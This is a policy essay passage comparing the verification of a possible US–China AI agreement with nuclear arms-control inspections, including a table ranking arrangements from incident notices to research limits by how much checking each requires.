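Sacks's contrast between China and the Soviet Union makes the Cold War sound easier than it was. The United States and the Soviet Union did not trust each other either, but they came to share the locations of their nuclear bases and to admit each other's inspectors under constant escort. They also began with what they could check. Their first agreement on limiting long-range missiles, in 1972, counted launchers instead of warheads because it relied on satellites, which could detect launchers but not warheads. American and Chinese negotiators could similarly begin with the largest data centres.

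Inspections can also fail if they cover only what a government declares. In the 1980s, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites and missed its secret weapons programme. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the agency later began to combine inspections with a much wider range of information about each country. An AI agreement would need to use both from the start.

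In some ways AI is harder to monitor than nuclear weapons:

- A bomb needs uranium or plutonium, which is difficult to produce. Anyone with access to a model's weights can copy them.
- Counting a missile does not reveal how to build one, while checking a training run may involve a company's most valuable secrets.
- Private companies own most AI chips and use them mainly for ordinary business, so finding a chip says little about whether anyone is breaking the rules.
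- A missile treaty could remain useful for decades, but a compute limit may be out of date within a year or two.

A small violation may also matter more with AI than with nuclear weapons. By the 1970s each superpower could destroy the other many times over, so a few hidden missiles would not have changed much. If AI can speed up its own development, one hidden project might produce a large advantage. In the game above, that would raise the payoff for racing alone and make early detection more important.

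However, very few companies supply advanced chips, and training a frontier model usually takes months. Inspectors could start by counting chips at those companies, and they would have some time to notice a violation. As Sacks says, neither government could confidently check a limit on AI development today, but he is wrong to treat this as a permanent difference from nuclear weapons. Governments have had decades to improve nuclear inspections and have hardly begun with AI.

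Some of the nuclear experience could apply directly. Camp and Bachman recommend that American national laboratories help run expert dialogues with China. Their recommendation includes the Cooperative Monitoring Center at Sandia, where they work.

### How much checking each arrangement needs

The table ranks the arrangements that the two governments might make, from those that need the least checking to those that need the most.

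| Arrangement | What the other side has to check | Can it do so now? |
|---|---|---|
| Incident notices | Whether the facts in a warning are true | Largely, by comparing them with its own records |
| Exchange of testing methods | Whether a method works | Yes, by trying it |
| Published safety tests | Whether the results are accurate | Yes for open-weight models; closed models require access |
| A list of large data centres | Whether the list is complete | Mostly, for the largest sites |
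| Required tests before release | Whether the company tested the same model that it released | In part, with the company's help |
| Limits on training | Whether anyone used too much compute anywhere | Not with confidence |
| Limits on research | What researchers are working on | No proven method |

Much more checking is needed when a government has to prove that something did not happen. A company can show that it tested a model by letting inspectors repeat the test. But to show that it has trained no other large model, it has to account for all its chips, and its government has to show that nobody else in the country has a hidden data centre. Many of the methods that still need research are for proving that something did not happen.

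Incident notices need the least checking because a false one would do far less harm than a secret training project run by one country while the other slowed down under a treaty.

Required tests before release are probably the most ambitious step the two governments could try soon. They could start with open-weight models, which both sides can examine after release, and then use confidential computing for closed ones. If a company cheated, the other country would have lost little, because testing its own models is worthwhile anyway. The governments could use these trials to learn how often the equipment fails and whether it leaks secrets before relying on it for anything that affects the balance of power.

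Verifying limits on training would first require much more investment. Baker and colleagues call for pilot programmes and for expert teams that try to break each method before governments depend on it. Funding has been small so far. In 2024, grants for secure devices that monitor AI chips, one of the main lines of research, came to $4.1 million, about the price of 130 H100 chips.
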